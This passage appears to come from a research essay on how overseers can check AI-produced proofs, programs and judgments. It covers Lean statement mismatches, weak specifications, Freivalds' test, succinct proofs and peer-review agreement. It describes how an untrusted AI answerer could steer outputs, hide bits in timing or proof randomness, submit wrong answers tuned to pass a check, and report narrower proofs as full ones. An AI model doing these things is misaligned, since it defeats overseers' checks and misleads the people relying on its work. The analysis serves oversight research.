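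A Lean proof can also differ from the paper published with it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and released a paper and Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared several estimates in the paper with the closest Lean theorems. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of its input than of its output. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. They also found an estimate where both the bound and the argument for it differ. A chatbot they asked about the first lemma found the same mismatch in under four minutes.

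They also gave a chatbot a deliberately wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. The chatbot's Lean version used the correct factorisation and compiled. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the kernel's acceptance of it was no evidence for the user's argument.

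Hansen expects that the Navier–Stokes mismatch won't affect the theorem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. An overseer who uses only the theorem loses nothing, but one who relies on a lemma from the paper, or on its explanation of why the theorem holds, is relying on text that the kernel never checked and that the answerer was free to word as it chose.

Several groups have tried to make the human part of the work easier. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a tool that shows each assumption of a Lean theorem next to the matching phrase in the paper, so that authors can compare the statements without reading the proofs. In tests described in *KAPPA* (2026), a single AI agent with access to Lean reported some results as proved when it had proved only narrower statements than those in the source paper. *KAPPA* proposes a system that checks each statement against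 the printed text before trying to prove it. Its designers tested it on 42 results from seven papers, which they consider too few to estimate an error rate. For the large AI-written proof mentioned above, the team and one of the original paper's authors read the main theorem and all the definitions behind it.

People can also write the statement before the AI starts work. *Formal Conjectures* is a public collection of unsolved problems stated in Lean, and its maintainers ask users to report or correct incorrectly formalized statements. Rute hoped that such files would give each problem a canonical formal target. An answerer then cannot choose the wording, and readers have time to find mistakes before anyone claims a proof. An answerer could still exploit any mistake that readers missed.

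### Proofs that experts have to judge

When a proof is not in formal language, people have to check the argument as well as the statement. First Proof, a challenge with ten research-level problems, tests whether AI systems can produce checkable proofs in specialised fields. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten. Leading experts wrote the problems and had already solved them, but OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A known solution helps less here than in a competition with short answers, because a correct proof may differ from the known one.

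Experts can check a proof quickly. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the argument that they had checked themselves. Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with the Connes result, which was still in dispute four weeks after its release despite its Lean proof. But the speed in May depended on five suitable experts being available and choosing to work on one result.

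OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* offered Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised more. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and that two of the three manuscripts built on the same construction. Lean's kernel would have rejected any proof that depended on the wrong sign. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim.

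Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked. If the 42% applies equally to the 372 families, about 216 of them depend on human readers to check them. An expert who spent two weeks on each family would need more than eight years of full-time work to judge them. The average result took the model the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

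OpenAI has since handled a longer proof differently. In late October it said that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem, in 1,147 pages. It has not released the proof, and a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it. The committee's members have said they want to be convinced the proof is correct before anyone else sees it.

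## Program specifications and delegated computations

An overseer who only needs to know that a theorem is true can discard the proof once a kernel has accepted it, but one who asks for a program has to keep and run it, so the answerer's choices in writing it continue to have effects. A program's specification serves the same purpose as a theorem's statement. It fixes what the program must do with every permitted input, and the answerer can supply a formal proof that the program does so. But many different programs can satisfy the same specification, because it fixes only behaviour.

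### What a specification leaves free

Suppose an overseer wants a program that sorts hotels by price, and ten of the hotels cost exactly £100. The specification requires the output to contain the same hotels as the input, with no hotel cheaper than the one before it. (Without the first requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.) The ten hotels can appear in any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which leaves log₂ 3,628,800, or about 21.8, bits of choice. An answerer could use this choice to write a program that puts one chain's hotels ahead of others at the same price every time it runs.

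The overseer can remove this choice by also requiring that hotels with equal prices keep their order from the input. Only one output then meets the specification, so a proof of correctness also proves that the output is the designated one. But whoever supplies the input now decides which of the ten hotels comes first, so the overseer should not let the answerer choose the input order either.

Even when a specification allows only one output for each input, different programs can satisfy it. Insertion sort takes each record in turn and inserts it into place among those already sorted. Merge sort sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves. Both keep tied records in their input order, so they always give the same output. But on a million records in reverse order, insertion sort makes about 500 billion comparisons and merge sort makes at most about 20 million. At 100 million comparisons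 per second, insertion sort takes about 83 minutes and merge sort takes at most about a fifth of a second. The specification allows either program, and it doesn't restrict the program's memory use or how its code is written.

Some of this freedom is easy to remove. A program that can take either one second or two can send one bit per run to anyone who times it, but the overseer can prevent this by holding every result until a fixed time, as Christiano's filter did. A trusted compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, discards the comments and can discard the names of variables. The choice of algorithm is harder to remove. The rule "give the alphabetically first program that meets the specification" picks out a single program, but to confirm that a program is the first, the overseer would have to show that every earlier one fails. Alan Turing's work on whether programs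 ever stop implies that no procedure can do this in general. With limits on running time and input size, the check is possible in principle but far too slow to be practical.

Software engineers usually want a specification to leave open how the code is written. At least two experts reviewed each problem in *VeriContest* (2026), a set of programming problems for testing AI models, partly to remove constraints that would needlessly dictate how to write the program. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, tested AI agents on whole collections of related programs and found that when the original algorithm was hard to verify, the agents sometimes wrote a simpler one that met the same specifications. This is sensible engineering, but it means a proof of correctness can't show why an answerer preferred one program to another.

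An incomplete specification also leaves some behaviour unconstrained. One example in *Vero* is a bank ledger in which a new account must have a balance of zero. On its own, that requirement would allow a program that empties every other account whenever it creates a new one. Ye and colleagues reduce this risk by using several requirements that interact, and their benchmark has 2,705 specifications for 743 functions.

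### What it costs to prove a program correct

For decades, few working programs were fully proved correct because the proofs took too much work. The best-known exception is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, its developers completed a proof that its C code behaves as an abstract specification requires. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, reports 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of verified code, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The project took about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and new research. The proof did not cover another 1,200 lines of C that start the system up, or 600 lines of assembly code.

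The proof for the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel took a little over two. Almost all of the verification work went into writing the proof, which an untrusted answerer can do because a computer can check the result. The overseer has to supply the specification, and the first version of seL4's took one person about four months.

Even this proof did not constrain the kernel's speed. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, point out that devices such as medical implants need a timely response as well as correct behaviour. Their first analysis found that the kernel could take around one second to respond in the worst case. After reworking parts of the kernel, they could guarantee a response within 481 microseconds, and the longest delay they observed was 95 microseconds. They had not yet verified all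 the changes.

AI models have since made proofs of small programs far less work to produce. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. They used three systems: Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier; Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust; and Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to write more of it. For most tasks, each model had five attempts.

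| System | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

The benchmark's abstract reports the right-hand column, but an overseer with access to only one model should expect the lower figures. These results also go out of date quickly. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 could write a Verus proof at the first attempt for only 14% of the VeriContest problems, even when given the specification and the program. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems they derived from the benchmark's 1,007 problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792.

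The two results are not directly comparable. Serbanuta and colleagues work for the company that makes the prover, and they used Lean instead of Verus, with up to 40 official checks per theorem. But they also ran Opus 5.5 under the benchmark's original Verus procedure on the 50 problems with the longest proofs, and it failed on only one, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the model. Cheaper models also did well, with GPT-6.1 Sol proving all ten theorems in a sample for about $0.40 each.

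Results on other software are less complete. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of 100 tasks drawn from a benchmark of 500 software proofs, but the study did not run the full benchmark. Writing both the programs and the proofs for a larger system is harder. In August 2026, the best agent tested by Ye and colleagues fully solved 27 of their 43 collections of programs but proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones. The agents tended to prove each specification separately instead of building up shared lemmas, and their changes to one program often broke proofs elsewhere.

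A verifier must also make sure that the program it checked is the one that will run. Lean lets a programmer attach separate executable code to a mathematical definition, so an answerer could prove a theorem about the definition while the computer runs something else. Ye and colleagues screen for this trick. Serbanuta and colleagues face a related problem because their system proves theorems about a Lean translation of the Rust code. They ran the translations of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases and found no differences, which is good evidence that the translator is correct but not a proof.

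### Specifications that are too weak

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that if models can write programs and proofs, the difficult part is saying what the program should do, and notes that most users start with an informal description. The VeriContest results for GPT-5.5 only partly support this. Given a description, the model wrote a working program 92% of the time but a satisfactory specification only 48% of the time, yet it was still weakest at writing proofs. Given the newer results on proofs, specifications are the larger problem.

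A specification can be so weak that every program meets it. For example, it may apply only to inputs that can't exist, or require only that the output equal itself. A less obvious failure is to leave out one requirement. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a function that should return a shortest list from a collection. A model's specification required the result to be as short as the shortest list in the collection, but didn't require it to be in the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still meet the specification. An answerer free to put any 32-bit number in place of the 9 would have 32 bits of choice, while the intended specification allows only [3] and so leaves none.

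In the *VerusEval* experiment, AI models received finished programs and wrote specifications and proofs for them. Verus accepted 7,134 of the 13,716 results, and Wang and colleagues assessed the 7,081 that contained a runnable version of the function in question. They checked each specification for triviality, tested it on examples and compared it with a reference specification. Only 42.3% passed all three checks, though just 104 specifications, about 1.5%, failed the triviality check.

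The 42.3% figure probably makes the specifications look worse than they were. A specification failed the comparison with the reference whenever Verus could not prove the two equivalent, so some that failed may have been equivalent. Cases with a concrete counterexample or a proof of triviality make up about 24% of the accepted results. The models were also mostly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 4. Still, 24% is a serious error rate for specifications that had already passed a verifier, and these models had no particular reason to leave gaps.

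People's specifications also have gaps. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful results by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from their sources. *AlgoVeri* (2026) cites a report by the AI company Harmonic of errors in 10% of the specifications in Verina, a widely used benchmark with 189 problems. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) found defects in 8.5% of the same benchmark. In *VerusEval*, reviewers examined 61 reference specifications that automatic screening had flagged as suspicious and judged 36 probably defective. After the team restored a missing requirement in one of these, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed to match the original were equivalent to the repaired version.

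Testing the specification on examples helps, but it can miss the gaps that a hostile answerer would look for. Wang and colleagues made 943 specifications that they knew were slightly wrong, and their test cases caught 82% of them. In one that the tests missed, the deleted requirement had excluded empty lists, and no test tried an empty list that the other requirements would have allowed.

### Does a specification save any work?

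A long-standing objection to formal verification is that writing down exactly what a program should do takes as much work as writing the program. If so, an overseer who can't trust the AI to write the specification saves no work by having it write the program. The objection is strongest for software such as phone apps, where customers often find out what they want only by trying a version, and where nobody has a complete list of the ways an attacker could get in.

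A specification doesn't always grow with its program. The specification for sorting, for example, stays the same however elaborate the sorting program becomes. The first version of seL4's specification took four months, compared with more than two years for the kernel, but later work on the proof led to some 300 changes to the specification. An overseer should therefore expect a specification to take more work than its first draft, since people find some of its mistakes only when they try to prove that a program meets it.

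Serbanuta and colleagues give an example where the objection largely succeeds. The task is to reverse the digits of a whole number and return 0 if the result is too large for 32 bits. Their specification defines the right output with a short function that removes one digit at a time, which is also how the program works. The specification is a little simpler because it can use numbers of any size, so it doesn't have to avoid overflow. But anyone who can write it can probably write the program.

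The difficulty is especially awkward for an overseer who wants to remove choice. A loose specification, such as "return any route under 100 kilometres", can be short but allows many outputs. A specification that allows only one output for each input defines a function, and the overseer may end up writing a slow program to define it. Sorting is easier because one extra sentence about ties is enough to fix the output. Where a slow program is the shortest way to specify a single output, the answerer can still supply a faster program and a proof that the two always agree. The overseer then gains speed and leaves the answerer no choice of output, but has already done much of the thinking.

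Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, replies that people don't need a full specification for every purpose. He describes a range from a few tests that rule out likely misunderstandings to complete specifications and special-purpose languages that generate correct code automatically. This is reasonable advice for ordinary software, where the aim is to catch mistakes, but a few tests do much less against an answerer that deliberately chooses among the programs that pass them. A partial specification can still be useful if it covers the behaviour the overseer fears most, such as a requirement that the program never send data over the network.

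Another reply is that the AI can write the specification and the overseer can read it, which is less work than writing it. The tool described in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* produced specifications equivalent to the reference for 150 of Verina's 189 problems, and specifications that contradicted the problem for only three. But an AI that writes the specification can make it loose enough to let it choose among several answers, and the overseer may overlook what is missing. A missing clause like "the result must be in the collection" is easier to notice if the overseer has first written down what they expect.

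In *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues that people save little time if they have to review AI-written code by hand, but that they could use proven code without looking at it. An overseer worried about steering can skip the code only if the specification covers everything about the program that matters. The overseer then reads the specification instead of the code, which is worthwhile for a kernel or a sorting program but not for a program that reverses digits.

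### Checking a matrix product

Sometimes the overseer already has a program but asks the AI for its result on a particular input because running it would take too long. If the program always gives the same result for the same input, exactly one answer is correct. A correctness check then leaves the AI no choice except whether to answer. The overseer doesn't need to write a separate specification, because the program already serves as one.

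Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, makes up most of the work of running a neural network. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows and n columns. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the result in about n² steps.

Let A and B be the n × n matrices and C the answerer's claimed product. The overseer picks a column r of n random 0s and 1s, then computes Br, A(Br), and Cr. If C is correct, A(Br) equals Cr. Each of these three multiplications takes only n² steps, because it multiplies a matrix by a single column.

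Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the answerer changes the last number to 51. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
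| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

A random r catches the error in any false C at least half the time. If some entry of C is wrong, at most one of the two values for the digit of r that multiplies that entry can hide the error, whatever the other digits are. A false product passes 20 independent trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or less than one in a million. The overseer has to draw r after the answerer has committed to C, because an answerer that knew r could easily construct a false product that passes.

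For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes 10¹² multiplications, while 20 trials take 20 × 3 × 10⁸ = 6 × 10⁹, about 1/167 as many. For matrices with fewer than 60 rows, 20 trials take more work than computing the product, but as with the 900-digit sum, the check still leaves the answerer no choice.

### Succinct proofs of computation

Freivalds' test works only for matrix products, but a succinct proof can show that almost any program gave a certain output on a certain input. The overseer can check the proof much faster than it could run the program. The sum-check protocol described earlier belongs to the same family of methods, but it required the prover to add up an infeasible number of terms to rule out every earlier assignment. Here the prover only has to prove that it ran one program, so its work grows in proportion to the program's running time, or slightly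 faster than that.

The prover first records every step of the computation. If the prover falsified one step in a million, an overseer who checked 100 random steps would find it only one time in 10,000. So the prover has to encode the record as a polynomial, an expression such as 3x² + 2x + 1 but with about a million terms. Two different polynomials of this size can agree at no more than about a million points, so a single false step changes the polynomial's value almost everywhere. If the overseer draws a point at random from 2⁶⁴ possible values, a false claim about the polynomial passes with a probability of less than one in a trillion, so a few random checks are enough.

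The prover must commit to the polynomial before it learns which points the overseer will check. It does so by sending a hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if the prover changed the polynomial. Most practical systems also derive the random points from these hashes, which replaces the exchange of messages with one short message that anyone can check later.

The hashes make the guarantee weaker than a Lean proof's. Proofs of false results exist, and the overseer has to assume that the answerer can't find one, which seems safe with today's computers. The answerer may also have some choice in the random numbers it uses to build the proof, and could hide a message in them. A trusted program should therefore check the proof, delete it and release only the output.

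The prover does most of the added computation. For ordinary programs, producing a proof has typically taken thousands of times as much computation as running the program, and often far more, though the methods are improving. At 10,000 times, a one-second computation needs nearly three hours of proving on the same machine. The 2024 zkLLM paper reports that its system for proving the output of language models can prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Running such a model once over a similar amount of text takes a second or less on a comparable chip, so the proof took about a thousand times as long.

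A succinct proof can therefore let the overseer check an answer with very little computation, while greatly increasing the total computation the answer requires. An overseer with a good enough computer would often do better to run the program again. Succinct proofs are most useful when the overseer cannot rerun the program, either because the computation is too large or because its owner keeps part of it secret, as a company might with its model weights.

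### Rounding in language models

All of these methods assume that the computation has one exact result. Language models usually run on approximate arithmetic, where the result can depend on the order of additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

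An overseer who uses Freivalds' test on such results has to accept small differences, so an answerer can choose among slightly different results. If the overseer ignored the last binary digit of each entry, a product with 10,000 rows and columns would leave 100 million bits of choice, enough to hide a 12-megabyte file. Succinct proofs usually avoid this by turning the model's numbers into whole numbers, whose sum doesn't depend on the order in which they are added. The exact result is then unique, though it comes from a slightly altered model.

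A tiny rounding difference can change a language model's answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in the simplest setting it always picks the token with the highest score. If two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can reverse their order, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token. Suppose every path through an answer has ten such near-ties, and an overseer accepts either token each time. Whoever runs the model could then choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 answers, and the overseer would attribute the difference to rounding.

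Such differences arise in normal use. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server's chips add numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits He and collaborators at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this as a frequent reason why the same prompt gives different answers. The routines on the chip may give the same results every time for the same batch, but a user can't control which other requests are in it. *DiFR* (2025) explains that in models that send different tokens to different parts of the network, other people's requests can also affect which part handles a token.

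Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is a set of batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that such routines have produced outputs identical to the last bit across repeated runs and changing batches. *DiFR* points out that, on fixed hardware and software, a verifier can then rerun the model and check for exact equality. That check takes as much computation as producing the answer, but it leaves whoever ran the model no choice of output. Checking becomes much harder when providers use different chips and software, which is common, because the outputs of honest providers then no longer match exactly.

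Batch-invariant routines are slow. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server handling eleven requests, only one of which needed a reproducible answer. The whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the server's output fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second. *CoRun* (2026) argues that reproducibility does not require full batch invariance, and aims to make answers reproducible with less overhead by controlling how the server schedules and pads its batches.

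The routines are only one part of the server, which may also split a long prompt into pieces, reuse stored results from earlier requests or predict several tokens ahead. Any of these can change the numbers that reach the chip. *Vosti* (2026) therefore specifies deterministic behaviour for the whole system, including the scheduler and the store of earlier results. This is again a problem of specification, because the overseer has to know that the server's internal choices affect only its speed.

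Many systems also pick tokens partly at random to make the text more varied. Reproducing such an answer requires the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. The overseer has to supply the seed, because otherwise whoever runs the model could try 1,024 seeds and submit the answer they liked best. That would give them up to 10 bits of choice, and an exact rerun with the chosen seed would still confirm the answer.

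Deterministic inference constrains the people and machines that run a model, but not the model itself. If training has inclined a model to recommend a particular company's investment fund, every exact rerun will recommend the same fund. The answer is canonical in that the weights, prompt and seed fix it in advance, but an overseer who doesn't trust the model has no reason to trust its weights as the rule for choosing an answer.

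## Outputs that need judgment

A proof checker or program verifier needs a precise statement of what counts as correct, and many requests have none. A company asks whether to open a factory in Vietnam, a journal editor asks whether a paper deserves publication, and a doctor asks for a short summary of the research on a drug. Competent people would answer each of these differently and disagree about which other answers were acceptable.

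The remedies all start from a set of correct answers. "Give the alphabetically first good strategy" identifies one strategy only if people agree on which strategies are good, and a random draw requires the same agreement. The company learns little from comparing independent answerers, because honest advisers often disagree about strategy too. Waiting for the results doesn't settle the matter either, because the company can try only one strategy, which may fail through bad luck or succeed when another would have done better.

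### Five studies out of twelve

Suppose there are twelve sound studies of the drug, of which seven found a benefit and five found none. The doctor has asked for a summary that cites five studies, and the AI describes each one accurately. The number of possible selections is

12! / (5! × 7!) = 792,

so the AI has log₂ 792, or about 9.6, bits of choice in which studies to cite. Of these selections, 21 include only studies that found a benefit, and one consists of the five that found none. The doctor could check every sentence in any of these 22 summaries and find no mistake.

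If reading a study takes an hour, checking the sentences takes five hours. To see whether the selection is fair, the doctor also has to find and read the other seven studies, which brings the total to at least twelve hours. By then the doctor has done most of the work of writing the summary, so checking takes much less work than writing only if the doctor doesn't check the selection.

The doctor could require three studies that found a benefit and two that found none, roughly the proportions in the research. This rules out the most one-sided summaries but still allows 350 selections, or about 8.5 bits. For example, the AI could cite the three most impressive positive studies and the two smallest negative ones.

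A stricter rule, such as "cite the five largest studies" or "draw five at random", removes the AI's choice of studies. But both rules need a complete list of the sound studies, and deciding which studies are sound often takes judgment. If experts disagree about four more studies and the doctor would accept any of them, the AI can choose from 4,368 sets of five, or about 12 bits. Mechanical rules also give up some of what the doctor wanted from the AI. The five largest studies may all be old or have tested the wrong dose, and an expert would have noticed and picked others.

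### Wentworth and Christiano on checking

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that checking is not generally easier than generating. He thinks many people get the opposite idea from the P versus NP question. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so a difference between P and NP would not imply anything about other problems.

His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts. This is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops is enough, but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

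Paul Christiano, who devised the genie scheme, replied that people's confidence in checking comes from everyday experience. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He compared Wentworth's example to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is barely over six inches, the customer needs precise instruments and a definition of "tall" to check it, but can instead ask for a taller pile. Likewise, if the answerer submits a program that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, the overseer can reject it and ask for one that obviously halts.

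Wentworth answered that unclear cases are only part of the problem. A check has to work on anything the answerer might submit, and an answerer with its own aims will look for submissions that fool both the check and the overseer. The overseer then sees nothing unclear and never asks for another submission. Wentworth added that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to an AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching it when it cheats.

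Christiano also replied that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. An attacker can hide a security hole anywhere in a program, so the defender has to search everywhere. But if a second AI finds the hole, the overseer only has to check that one claim, if necessary by watching the attack succeed. Entrants in the Underhanded C contest hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Christiano had looked at results from the contest and thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone explained them. He asked for examples of flaws that remain hard to confirm.

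Wentworth doubted that a lack of examples proved much, because people would mostly fail to notice such flaws. He pointed to juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though each side's lawyer attacks the other's case. One commenter objected that juries may be unreliable for other reasons. Another noted that confirming and fixing one flaw after another never shows that none are left.

Christiano seems to be right about security holes, since a working attack settles the argument. His reply is much weaker for the doctor's summary. A second AI could point out that the summary omits a trial of 3,000 patients, and the doctor could confirm this in a minute. But every summary that cites five of the twelve studies omits seven, so a critic could truthfully object to an omission in any of the 792 selections. The doctor still has to judge whether the omission matters. Rejecting unclear cases does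 not help either, because the AI can still choose among all the summaries that look clearly good.

In a later discussion, Wentworth gave the example of an office chair. Anyone can tell whether a chair holds them up, but people may have a sore neck for a long time before they realise that the chair and screen put their head at a bad angle. Buyers can easily get the properties they know how to check, but other properties matter to them too. One critic replied that he doesn't care about hidden faults in household goods unless making better ones from scratch would be easier than noticing the faults. This is a good reason to buy chairs and to delegate work in general, but it is less reassuring for an overseer worried about steering, because the answerer can choose freely wherever the overseer can't check.

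### How far experts agree

Peer review gives some idea of how well experts can check research, because a major AI conference has twice had two committees review the same papers. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the results for 882 papers:

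| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected, or authors withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected, or authors withdrew | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. If both had picked papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. The 23% slightly understates the disagreement, because it includes 118 papers counted as agreements that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on almost 27%.

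One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed even less about the best papers: they chose 29 and 25 for special presentations, and only three were on both lists. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports a similar result from the first experiment of this kind, in 2014, in which the committees agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted. Committees choosing at random would have agreed on 23.5%.

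Some of the disagreement in 2021 was over borderline papers. The organisers showed both sets of reviews to senior reviewers whose committees had disagreed and asked for their opinion. The reviewer considered the paper borderline in 48% of replies, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. In some cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. More careful checking would have helped in those cases, but it would help much less where experts had understood a paper equally well and disagreed about the value of its contribution.

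A paper that took months to write takes a reviewer only hours to check, but review still doesn't give an editor a set of correct papers to choose from. Each committee accepted about 23% of the papers, and 34% were accepted by at least one. An answerer that could submit to both committees and report only the better verdict would therefore get many more papers accepted without improving them.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked experts to review papers written by AI. They took the research questions from two unpublished conference submissions and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and a $3,000 budget for using the model. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then reviewed the AI papers and scored them 2 and 1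 out of 6, both clear rejections. These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Newer models may do better.

The agents could also send their drafts to AI reviewers. One reviewer recommended accepting early drafts that the others criticised heavily, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell how accurate the AI reviews were, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about these two papers.

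The human reviews were thorough, but each took days of work by people who had already spent months on the question, so the study covers only two papers. Reviewing a paper this way still takes the expert much less work than doing the research, but few overseers could do it for every paper an AI can write in a week.

### What an unreliable check lets through

False acceptances do more damage when correct answers are rare. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 candidate answers, of which 5% are correct, and a check accepts 95% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The check accepts 475 of the 500 correct answers and 475 of the 9,500 wrong ones. Half of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the check classifies 95% of all candidates correctly.

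In general, if a share p of the candidates is correct, and the check accepts a share a of the correct ones and a share f of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are correct is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × f).

| Correct candidates | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 5% | 95% | 1% | 83% |
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
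| 1 in 2⁴⁰ | 100% | 1 in 2¹⁰ | about 1 in a billion |

In the last row, the check accepts fewer than one in a thousand wrong answers, which would be an excellent error rate for a human expert. But among 2⁴⁰ possible outputs, it accepts about 2³⁰ wrong ones along with the single correct one. An answerer that could choose any accepted output would have about 30 bits of choice.

Taking a canonical answer, such as the alphabetically first accepted output, or drawing an accepted output at random can remove this choice, but either method would almost certainly give the overseer a wrong answer. Random constraints don't help, because they remove correct and wrong answers in about the same proportion.

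A second check can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. In the first example, the second check would accept about 451 of the remaining 475 correct answers and 24 of the 475 wrong ones, so about 95% of the answers that passed both would be correct. But if the first judge accepted a summary because it was well written, a similar judge may well accept it for the same reason. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) studies how to divide a computing budget between producing answers and checking them, and it allows for such correlated mistakes when the same verifier checks more than once.

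All these figures are averages over wrong answers that weren't chosen to pass the check. An answerer that knows which wrong answers the check accepts can submit one of those every time. In the first example, this raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong from half to all. An answerer that doesn't understand the check can still find such answers by trying many on a copy of it. If the check accepts 5% of wrong answers, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. If it accepts one in 2¹⁰, about 5,000 attempts give the same chance, and an AI can make those quickly.

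Freivalds' test for matrix products avoids this problem by drawing new random numbers for each check, so every false product has the same minimum chance of being caught, however carefully the answerer chose it. Human judges offer no such guarantee, because many of their weaknesses stay the same from one answer to the next, and an AI trained on their ratings can learn to exploit them.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

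Researchers trying to get better results from language models have studied a milder form of this problem, in which the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. The model writes many candidate answers to a question, and a verifier picks one. The experimenters know which answers are correct, so they can measure how often an imperfect verifier picks a wrong one.

In an early study, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs repeatedly until one passed a set of tests, then used a larger, hidden set to check which accepted programs were correct. With unlimited attempts, a model almost always gets something accepted eventually, but its accuracy can't exceed the share of its accepted programs that are correct. If that share is half, no amount of computing would raise the accuracy above 50%, and a stronger model that was right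 60% of the time on its first try would always do better. In the experiments, weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed, so some could never match one attempt by GPT-4o.

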